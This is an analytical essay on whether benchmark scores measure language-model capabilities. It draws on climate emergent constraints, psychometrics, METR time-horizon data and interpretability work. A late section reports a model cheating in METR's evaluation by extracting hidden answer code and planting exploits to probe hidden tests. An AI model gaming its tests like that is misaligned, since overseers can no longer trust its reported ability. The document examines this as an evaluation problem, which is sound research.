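|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | A few dozen climate models | 77 language models |
| $X$ | A quantity measurable today | Benchmark scores, reduced to three components |
| $Y$ | A projected change | Accuracy on another task |
| Case to predict | The real Earth | A stronger or newer language model |
| When anyone learns the true $Y$ | Decades later, if ever | As soon as somebody runs the test |

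A new language model is the same kind of thing as the models in the ensemble, so it is more reasonable to expect it to follow their pattern than to expect the Earth to follow the pattern of climate models. Researchers can also test this quickly. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted laws in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models. The predictions were accurate on the emergent tasks.

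However, Williamson and colleagues' 2021 review advises against extrapolating an emergent relationship beyond the models' range of $X$, and observational scaling laws are meant for such extrapolation. The newer models were also not fully independent, since they included Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, successors to families in the original fit. Many CMIP6 models similarly descend from CMIP5 models.

Larger ensembles don't necessarily contain more independent evidence. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. Ilić and Gignac had earlier kept only 591 of 3,862 models from the same leaderboard, mainly to remove redundant ones. The leaderboard closed in March 2025 because its benchmarks did not assess newer models' reasoning or their ability to carry out tasks on their own. A relationship found in these models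 might therefore fail in later ones, as several emergent constraints did in CMIP6.

### A dominant component without a common cause

Ruan and colleagues interpret the first component as "general capability". They calculate it as a weighted average of all the scores, which makes the method robust. But an average of the scores cannot cause them, so something else has to explain why they rise and fall together.

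Psychologists began arguing about a similar question more than a century ago. Charles Spearman treated each mental test score as the sum of a general factor and a factor specific to the test. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) recounts that Godfrey Thomson realized as early as 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. In his alternative, each test draws on a random sample of many small, independent elements.

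Suppose there are 1,000 elements, each of which varies between people with a variance of 1, and a score is the sum of the 600 elements that the test uses. The variance of each score is 600. Two tests share 60% of 600 elements on average, or 360, and only the shared elements contribute to their covariance. The correlation is therefore 360/600, or 0.6. In general, if each test uses a fraction $p$ of $N$ elements,

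$$r = \frac{p^2N}{pN} = p.$$

When $k$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component carries this share of the variance:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

With ten tests and $r = 0.6$, the first component explains 6.4/10, or 64%, of the variance. The model contains no general factor, and no element makes up more than a six-hundredth of any score. But a researcher who saw only the scores would find a dominant component with a positive weight on every test, and might well call it general intelligence.

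Eight equally correlated benchmarks would each have to draw on about 77% of the elements for the first component to carry 80% of the variance, as Ruan and colleagues found. This simple version of the model doesn't fit their data completely, because it would divide the remaining variance equally among the other seven components. The first three would then carry about 86%, instead of the 97% observed. Benchmarks probably draw on overlapping groups of elements, with the programming and mathematics tests sharing more than a random sample would. Adding such groups to the model wouldn't require a single general ability.

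According to *Measuring mental capacity*, a modern version of Thomson's model is statistically indistinguishable from the general-factor model, although the two imply very different things about how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a page of research notes, tentatively suggests one way to tell them apart. A model with a few factors confines the expected scores to a flat surface with few dimensions, while Thomson's model may not if it has more elements than there are tests. Noise in real scores makes this difference harder to detect.

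Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's model is only illustrative and essentially restates Spearman's ideas. He also notes that Thomson did not claim the mind physically works this way. These points may count against the model as a theory of intelligence, but an illustration is enough to show that a dominant component does not prove a common cause.

The correlations between existing models look the same under both explanations, but changing the models would have different effects under each. In the example, each test uses about 240 elements that a given second test does not. Training that improves only those elements would raise the first score and leave the second unchanged. If a single general ability caused both scores, improving it would raise both.

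### Training scale as a common cause

Scale is an obvious candidate for a common cause in language models, and one that people lack. Larger models with more training tend to do better at most things. To see how much of the correlation scale explains, Kearns examined scores on 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that covers skills from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between puzzle sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the model's number of parameters.

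Kearns also used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but gives each benchmark its own error term. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzle sets shared, and Kearns concludes that it is apparently a proxy for size. That conclusion is too strong, because size explained only 47% of the variance in the factor, and if size were the only common cause, the correlation of 0.48 should have been close to zero. The rest of the variance could come from the amount and quality of training data, which can differ greatly between two models of the same size, or from abilities that several puzzle sets share.

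Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which a language model's size influences several capabilities and these influence the scores. In this model, two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, replace the single dominant one. Including size can't be the cause of the split, because another version left size out and its two largest factors still had 41% and 37%. Like the structured model, that version related capability to scores through an S-shaped curve. Whether one factor dominates seems to depend on how the researcher expresses the scores, which is another reason not to treat a dominant factor as a discovery about what is inside the language models.

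The structured model also predicted a withheld set of puzzles somewhat better than an observational scaling law, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single set of puzzles. Kearns says the model cannot support conclusions about causes, even though it treats size as an upstream influence.

Capability can be real even if scale drives the scores. In the snow-albedo constraint, the brightness of deep snow is an upstream cause of both $X$ and $Y$, and it is part of the mechanism. But it matters how the shared cause affects each of them. More training might improve one internal computation that the model uses for both the benchmark and the target task, or it might improve a separate computation for each. If scale correlates at 0.8 with the benchmark score and at 0.7 with the target task, separate computations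 would still produce a correlation of 0.56 between the two through scale alone.

This would become a practical problem if developers stopped scaling everything together. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the first component might be a suitable target to optimize in the initial stage of training. If the benchmarks and the target task use separate computations, a developer could raise the component without improving the task. Nowack and Watson-Parris give the same warning about adjusting a climate model until its $X$ matches observations.

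### When a score measures an attribute

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. They often assess it through correlations. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on a geography test (discriminant validity). Kearns argues that if a mathematics benchmark correlates just as strongly with geography benchmarks as with other mathematics benchmarks, its scores are no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

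Many benchmark designers offer little evidence of either kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks. Of the articles reviewed, 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

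Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that even good correlations would not establish that a test is valid. Under their simpler and stricter standard, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. McCullough (2017) explains in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* that a test can therefore fail because the attribute doesn't exist, or because it exists but something else causes the differences in scores.

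Thomson's model shows why this standard is stricter. Its tests agree with one another, so they have convergent validity, but no general factor causes the agreement. A proposed emergent constraint differs from a confirmed one in a similar way.

The causal standard concerns differences between test-takers. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a cause of differences between people need not describe anything that happens within one person, unless researchers also model the individual processes. For example, training compute can explain why one language model outscores another, but it is not a step in how either model solves a problem.

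### What it means for one model to have a capability

Saying what the attribute is also requires an account of capability in a single model. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". Trying, in their sense, doesn't require intentions. A model counts as trying to add if adding is the best explanation of its output. Researchers can test this by checking whether the answer changes when the numbers change but stays the same when only the wording does.

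Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so it isn't evidence that the model can add. Memorized answers similarly fail once the questions change. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and co-authors (not the McCoy of the cloud studies) on BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one statement follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

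On this account, a capable model can also fail. A poorly worded prompt can hide an ability, just as bad lighting can stop an expert from recognizing a forged vase. Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend testing a model under several sets of conditions, discarding outputs that do not count as attempts, and checking whether the model succeeds reliably on the rest under at least one set. If the model makes few attempts, the evidence is weak.

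Their behavioural test cannot distinguish two computations that produce the same outputs under all conditions. They accept that researchers may then have to examine and intervene on the model's internal representations.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) uses a less demanding definition of capability: a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. This definition is useful for finding weaknesses to correct with more training data, because a pattern of failures is more informative than one wrong answer. But a capability defined this way cannot explain the scores, because it is a summary of them.

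A benchmark can fail the causal standard of measurement even when every model has the capability it tests. Suppose all the models in an ensemble can add perfectly, but their scores on an addition benchmark range from 92% to 99% because some of them format their answers incorrectly. Differences in the ability to add then play no part in the differences in score. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require specific output formats, which can themselves be difficult for a model.

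### The chain from training to the target task

Together, these accounts imply that a mechanism has to explain how training produces an internal computation, how that computation leads to success on individual items, how those items determine the total score, and how the same computation contributes to the target task. No published standard sets out these requirements in this form.

For example, suppose $X$ is the score on a benchmark of arithmetic word problems and $Y$ is accuracy in checking invoice totals. The proposed mechanism might be that training on more worked arithmetic gives a model a more reliable procedure for carrying digits, which it uses for both tasks.

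| Link | What the mechanism has to state | What could produce the same pattern without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training → internal computation | Which differences in training make carrying more reliable | Training data that contains the benchmark's questions |
| Internal computation → success on items | Which items need carrying, and how far accuracy on them should fall without it | Shortcuts based on familiar wording or likely answers |
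| Success on items → total score | How much of the spread in scores comes from those items | Differences in formatting or background knowledge |
| Same computation → target task | Why checking invoices uses the same procedure | A separate skill that improves with the same training |

As in the climate examples, the expected sizes matter as well as the signs. Suppose the benchmark is multiple choice with four options, and every model can answer half of the items through a shortcut. The other half need the carrying procedure, and a model that can't apply it guesses. If $q$ is the share of these harder items that a model can really solve, its score is

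$$0.5 + 0.5\,[\,q + 0.25(1-q)\,].$$

A model that can solve none of the problems that need carrying still scores 62.5%. A score of 80% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.47, so a model with that score would fail on more than half of those problems. If invoices never allow the shortcut, the benchmark score would greatly overstate how well the model will check them. The benchmark could still rank the models perfectly, and $X$ and $Y$ could still be perfectly correlated.

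The target task can also require the same procedure on harder inputs. Bean and colleagues note that exams written for people without calculators use convenient numbers, so scores on them would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Someone who wants to use a benchmark to predict how well a model checks invoices should therefore first compare the sizes of the numbers in the benchmark and in the invoices.

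A chain this specific is feasible only for a narrow capability. "Reasoning" poses the same difficulty as equilibrium climate sensitivity because it depends on many processes, any of which could affect the score. Bean and colleagues report that 61.2% of the benchmarks define their target as a composite of several abilities, and they recommend measuring the components separately. This resembles the advice to constrain one climate feedback instead of the total warming.

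### What is harder and easier than in climate science

Climate scientists can sometimes derive the expected relationship from the conservation of energy. Language-model researchers have no comparable principle for deriving the coefficients $\theta_f$ and $\beta$. Earlier fits to data support both the straight line against the logarithm of compute and the S-shaped curve. The S-shaped curve also conveniently stays between 0 and 1, but so do many other curves. An observational scaling law takes its slope from the data, so researchers cannot use the slope to test the explanation the way they could for the snow-albedo constraint.

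Researchers who study language models have better access to the system they want to explain than climate scientists do. They can retrain a model with different data, change its internal computation and test it again. A climate scientist who verifies a mechanism in a simulation still has to show that the Earth works the same way, whereas a mechanism found in the language model people will use is already in the system whose behaviour they want to predict. It remains uncertain whether the mechanism still operates on users' inputs and whether other models in the ensemble use the same one.

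Companies keep the training data and internal workings of many leading models private, and Harding and Sharadin note that developers often surround a model with hidden instructions and filters that change its behaviour. Outside researchers can observe these models' scores and test changes to the prompt, but they cannot trace the first link in the chain or verify that two tasks use the same computation.

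## Testing a proposed link between scores and capability

The arithmetic example above was invented, but researchers have proposed explanations of real scores that make numerical predictions. The clearest one concerns agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. Researchers can test it in the same ways as an emergent constraint, by deriving what it predicts, finding the source of the pattern in the scores, and changing the models or the test.

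### A constant rate of failure

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the time a human expert needs for it, which is usually longer than the agent takes. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to each agent's success rate at different task lengths and uses it to estimate the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it should succeed 80% of the time.

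Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple reason why success falls with length. Suppose a task is a long sequence of steps, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human time, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-ct},$$

where $c$ is the failure rate. This is the equation for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through two such hours in a row. The explanation also implies that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

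Setting $S(t)$ equal to a success rate $p$ gives a length of $T_p = -\ln p / c$. The ratio of two horizons therefore doesn't depend on $c$:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

So an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, however capable the agent is. Like the slope of one for the snow-albedo constraint, this ratio comes from the mechanism rather than from a fit to the data.

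| Agent's model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Reported 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 56 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

Ord had the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and considered it within the margin of error. But the reported values are all below the prediction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) had already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter.

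The prediction is furthest off for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 80% horizon is less than a third of the predicted length. METR attributes the gap to a flatter success curve in its announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. But the model's 50% horizon is very uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes on the original set of tasks. A 50% horizon at the low end of that interval would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the reported 27.

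The results for Claude Mythos Preview are also inconclusive. Its 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes comes from a secondary source, Blockchain News' *Claude Mythos hits 3 hour METR horizon*. METR's interval for the 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The constant-rate prediction would match the reported 80% horizon exactly if the true 50% horizon were 9.6 hours, but would be too high by a factor of nearly six if it were 55 hours.

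### What the fitted curve contributes

Both horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR doesn't find the 80% horizon by looking for tasks that the agent completes four times out of five. The curve, given in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{b}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/b}.$$

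The ratio restates the slope $b$. A ratio of 0.32 requires a slope of about 1.22, while the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 correspond to a slope of 0.58. Anything that flattens the curve will therefore look like evidence against a constant failure rate.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve much shallower, because a steep curve would predict almost certain success on those tasks. To see how much this matters, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the agent succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.10 to more than 0.22.

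These failures are still a problem for the simplest version of Ord's model. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours should fail a one-minute task about once in a thousand attempts. If it fails more often, some failures must have a cause unrelated to length, such as a misread instruction or a faulty task. Adding a small fixed risk per task to the constant failure rate could account for these failures, but the ratio of the two horizons would then no longer test the constant rate alone.

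Errors in the task lengths flatten the curve too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When a task has no usable human time, researchers estimate its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. People had timed only five of the 31 tasks in the newer suite that take at least eight hours. A rough correction for these errors brings the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. METR warns against relying on such corrections, and this one moves the ratio only about a third of the way to 0.32.

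The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 also predate METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. The 27-minute figure is therefore partly a product of the method, although nothing suggests that the penalty accounts for most of the gap.

### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

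Hamilton (2026) fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the length scale. The failure rate stays constant during the task if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. At $k = 0.6$, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

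Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), writing that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. But he was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a $k$ similar to other agents', since an unusually low $k$ would have explained the large gap between its horizons.

The Weibull curve doesn't fit clearly better than METR's. Hamilton's comparison favoured each curve for seven models. Ord notes that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20, which matters for any work that needs reliable results. Curves that fit the available scores equally well can also imply very different explanations of failure.

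### Separating differences between tasks from changes within them

A falling failure rate here means that an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the next. But the short and long tasks in the data are different tasks. Ord noted in a footnote to his original proposal that tasks might have different failure rates, which alone could make the overall rate seem to decline.

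Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 240 minutes, the other half have a half-life of 15 minutes, and the failure rate is constant within each task. The average success rate is 80% at a length of about 10 minutes and 50% at about 45 minutes. The ratio of these lengths is 0.22, below the 0.32 expected if all tasks had the same constant failure rate, because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early and the longer successes come almost entirely from the easy ones. Someone fitting a single Weibull curve would find $k < 1$ and might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

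Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any METR curve with a slope of 1 or less exactly matches some mixture of constant failure rates. The slope of 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore compatible with a constant failure rate within each task, as are the Weibull curves that led Ord to withdraw his proposal. The original prediction of 0.32 does not hold for such a mixture, but the mechanism behind it could still be correct.

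Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six attempts at a task would have had the same outcome only about 3% of the time. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult as an average task 4.7 times as long.

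This variation also makes "80% success" ambiguous. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss gets an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty, but 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. Ord's prediction of 19 minutes is close to the first figure but more than 20 times the second. A statistician who works with METR replied that Moss's estimate includes errors in the guessed task lengths, and that a similar analysis gave much longer 80% horizons when it treated the tasks with guessed lengths separately.

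Repeated attempts at the same task offer a better test. If a task has a constant failure rate $c$, the chance that four independent attempts all succeed is

$$\left(e^{-ct}\right)^4 = e^{-c(4t)},$$

which equals the chance of completing a single task four times as long. This is true for every value of $c$, so it remains true when we average over easy and hard tasks, provided that the mixture of difficulties is the same at every length. The length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. In the example with two kinds of task, it would be about 11 minutes instead of 45.

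Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, who found that this length was on average only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. The agents' results are more consistent across attempts than even a mixture of constant rates predicts. Zhao also analyzed pairs of attempts and found that the implied failure rate rises with length for all five of the leading models on METR's original suite. Hamilton reached the opposite conclusion from much of the same data.

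That finding is fragile. When Zhao used only tasks that people had timed, none of the ten leading models on the newer suite had an interval that ruled out a constant rate. Attempts launched together may also fail together for technical reasons. Zhao tried to avoid this by comparing attempts from different batches, but only five of the ten models had enough data, and three of those five showed a rising rate. The work is a preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, although he checked the proofs himself.

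Even a secure result would have two possible explanations. Errors might accumulate, making the agent more likely to fail as it goes on. Or a task that takes a human twice as long might be more than twice as hard for the agent from the start. METR's data can't separate the two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) adds to the doubt about human time as a measure of difficulty. It estimates how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems and finds that this difficulty doesn't rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. An increase in an agent's horizon from 4 to 15 minutes may represent quite a small gain in ability.

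To find out what happens within a task, researchers have to vary its length while keeping everything else the same. Zhao suggests having agents repeatedly attempt longer and longer portions of the same task, and inserting errors to see whether they recover. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measures step-by-step reliability in agents that make business decisions, and reports that the risk of failure accelerates. This supports the idea that errors accumulate in that setting, but it can't show that they do in METR's programming tasks.

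### From the probability of an answer to a score

Marking the answer can also weaken the link between capability and a score. Developers can use the scale of a language model's training to predict quite accurately its average error in guessing the next word. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, asked why performance on particular tasks is so much harder to predict.

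Multiple-choice tests provide a clear case. For each question, a model assigns a probability to every option, and the usual rule marks it correct if the right option has the highest probability. The score therefore depends on how the model distributes probability among the *wrong* options as well. Here are two invented models answering one question:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Wrong answer 3 | Score |
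|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Larger model | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability but scores zero, because it also gives a higher probability to one particular wrong answer. A researcher who could perfectly predict the probability of the right answer would still get the score wrong without knowing how training affects the probability of each likely wrong answer, and this effect differs from question to question.

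The marking rule matters for the kind of decomposition that Caldwell and colleagues applied to climate sensitivity. A weak correlation between training and accuracy could mean that training has little effect on the relevant knowledge, or that it has a strong and regular effect that the marking rule obscures. Measuring the probability the model assigns to the right answer shows which explanation is correct.

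The same check can prevent the opposite error of assuming that a sudden jump in accuracy means the model has gained a new ability. The probability of the right answer may have been rising steadily until it passed that of the most likely wrong answer. METR's pass-or-fail tasks could hide gradual improvement in a similar way, but they have no fixed answer options whose probabilities researchers could inspect.

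### Giving every model the same preparation

A newer model may outscore an older one because it is more capable, or because its developer trained it on more material resembling the test, even if none of the test questions leaked. Practice with school mathematics problems, for example, can teach a model the expected style of answer as well as the mathematics. To address this problem, Dominguez-Olmedo and co-authors proposed training every model on the same material for the test task before comparing them.

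Suppose an older model scores 40% and a newer one 55%, but after identical practice they score 61% and 63%. The gap has shrunk from 15 points to 2, which suggests that most of it came from unequal practice. If they had scored 61% and 76% instead, unequal practice would be a poor explanation of the gap.

If both models had reached 99%, the test might have become too easy to show any remaining difference. The practice could also teach a real skill, so a smaller gap wouldn't prove that the newer model's original advantage was superficial. Researchers would need to check whether the practice also improves performance on the target task.

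Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions or answers during training, is a narrower problem. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving these out changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most models, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On four of those tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

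METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate, even though this looks suspicious. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized them. Claude Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve optimizing something. METR prefers the explanation that a handful of tasks can have a large effect on the result.

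Leaving out the public tasks can't distinguish between these explanations, because it removes a particular kind of work along with any leaked answers. New tasks that require the same kind of optimization but differ in their details would be more informative. A model that had memorized the originals should do much worse on the new versions, while one that had become better at optimization should do about equally well on both.

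Developers can also improve a score without seeing any answers. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most in 2025, and their topics were public. A company that trained a model heavily on those topics, even by accident, could lengthen the model's measured time horizon without an equal improvement elsewhere.

METR made a different kind of intervention when it replaced the software that gives agents their tools and manages their attempts. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The intervals around these estimates overlap heavily, so part of the change is luck. But a task-by-task comparison found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. Nobody had retrained either model, so the difference must have come from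 the test conditions.

### Inferring causes from scores alone

Experiments like these are expensive, and outsiders can't retrain most leading models. Some researchers therefore try to infer what produces the scores from the scores themselves. Jin and co-authors (2025) look for a hierarchy of capabilities in language models using causal representation learning, which aims to recover hidden causes and the influences between them.

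This is harder than finding components that summarize the scores. In Ruan and colleagues' equation, benchmark scores are approximately $\Gamma S$, where $S$ lists a model's hidden capabilities and $\Gamma$ contains the benchmarks' weights. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$\Gamma S = (\Gamma R^{-1})(R S).$$

The mixed capabilities $RS$ therefore fit the scores exactly as well as the original ones. For example, if $S$ contained mathematical ability and the ability to follow instructions, their sum and difference would fit equally well. The fit doesn't show which pair is real, let alone whether one ability influences the other.

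A causal method needs further assumptions to break this tie. It might assume that several groups of models share the same causal structure except for a few links. That could be reasonable for models built from the same starting model, but the scores aren't enough to establish it. An arrow from one capability to another should therefore be treated as a prediction. If following instructions influences mathematical performance, training that directly improves only instruction following should also raise mathematics scores by about the estimated amount.

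*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses rubrics and language-model annotators to rate what each task demands on a set of general scales. From these ratings it profiles benchmarks and language models' abilities, and it trains "assessors" to predict how the models will perform. The time a task takes a human, by contrast, reduces everything that makes the task difficult to one number.

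Rating the demands of each question helps show whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests, a concern that Kearns and others raise. If a supposed reasoning test mostly contains questions that require obscure knowledge, the ratings can show this before anyone runs a model. They also make the proposed explanation testable, because a model should fail on questions whose demands exceed its ability.

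But accurate predictions wouldn't show that the rated demands cause the failures. Questions rated as demanding more reasoning may also be longer, and the model may fail because of their length. The language models that rate the questions could also share blind spots with the models being tested. A stronger check would change one demand at a time. Researchers could make the numbers in an arithmetic problem larger while keeping its wording the same, then make the wording more obscure while keeping the numbers the same. If the scales describe real causes, each change should mainly lower the scores of models with low ability on the corresponding scale.

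### A score that depends on the treatment of cheating

All of these methods assume that a model that passes the test has succeeded at the task. This assumption caused problems for METR (2026) in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

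The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on what happens to these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at a task. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats successfully five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the attempts with cheating are excluded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The 30% figure measures how often the model solves the task in the intended way, given its present tendency to cheat. The 80% figure measures how often it gets a passing mark by any means.

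The middle figure, which excludes the runs where the model cheated, seems closest to a measure of ability. Excluding them follows Harding and Sharadin's advice to ignore outputs that don't count as attempts at the task. But the figure is only reliable if the model, without cheating, would have done about as well on those runs as it did on the others. If it cheats mainly when a task is too hard, the remaining runs will make it look more capable than it is. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

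METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research abilities. Some of those results came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

More runs of the same kind would narrow the intervals without resolving the disagreement between the three treatments. METR believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so researchers could close the known loopholes, state the rules more clearly and rerun the same tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol then solved most of the tasks it had cheated on, the standard method would have underestimated its ability. If it failed them, the cheating would have hidden a lack of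 ability.

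## Looking inside language models for the mechanism

Changing the test can rule out some explanations of a language model's score, but it doesn't show how the model computes its answers. Two models with the same score may compute their answers differently, and may therefore disagree on questions unlike those in the benchmark.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, demonstrated this with 100 copies of the early language model BERT. They trained every copy on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in the order of the examples. On the standard benchmark, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

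They then gave the copies a diagnostic test with questions that defeat the word-matching shortcut. One type of question asks whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on this type ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies, where guessing would give 50%. In the terms used for emergent constraints, $X$ was almost identical in every copy while $Y$ varied widely, so the benchmark score could not have predicted $Y$.

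These tests measured only behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using sentence structure and the others as using something close to an unordered list of words. It also cites evidence that the two groups ended training in separate regions of parameter space.

### Finding components and altering them

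Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. A language model splits text into tokens, such as words or numbers, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes the information at each token. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a particular input. A circuit is a small set of components that performs most of the computation for one task.

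In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the arithmetic circuit in four models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they would run a model on "226 − 68 =" and on "21 + 17 =", then repeat the first run with one component's output replaced by its output from the second. If the probability of 158 falls or the probability of 38 rises, that component matters to the answer.

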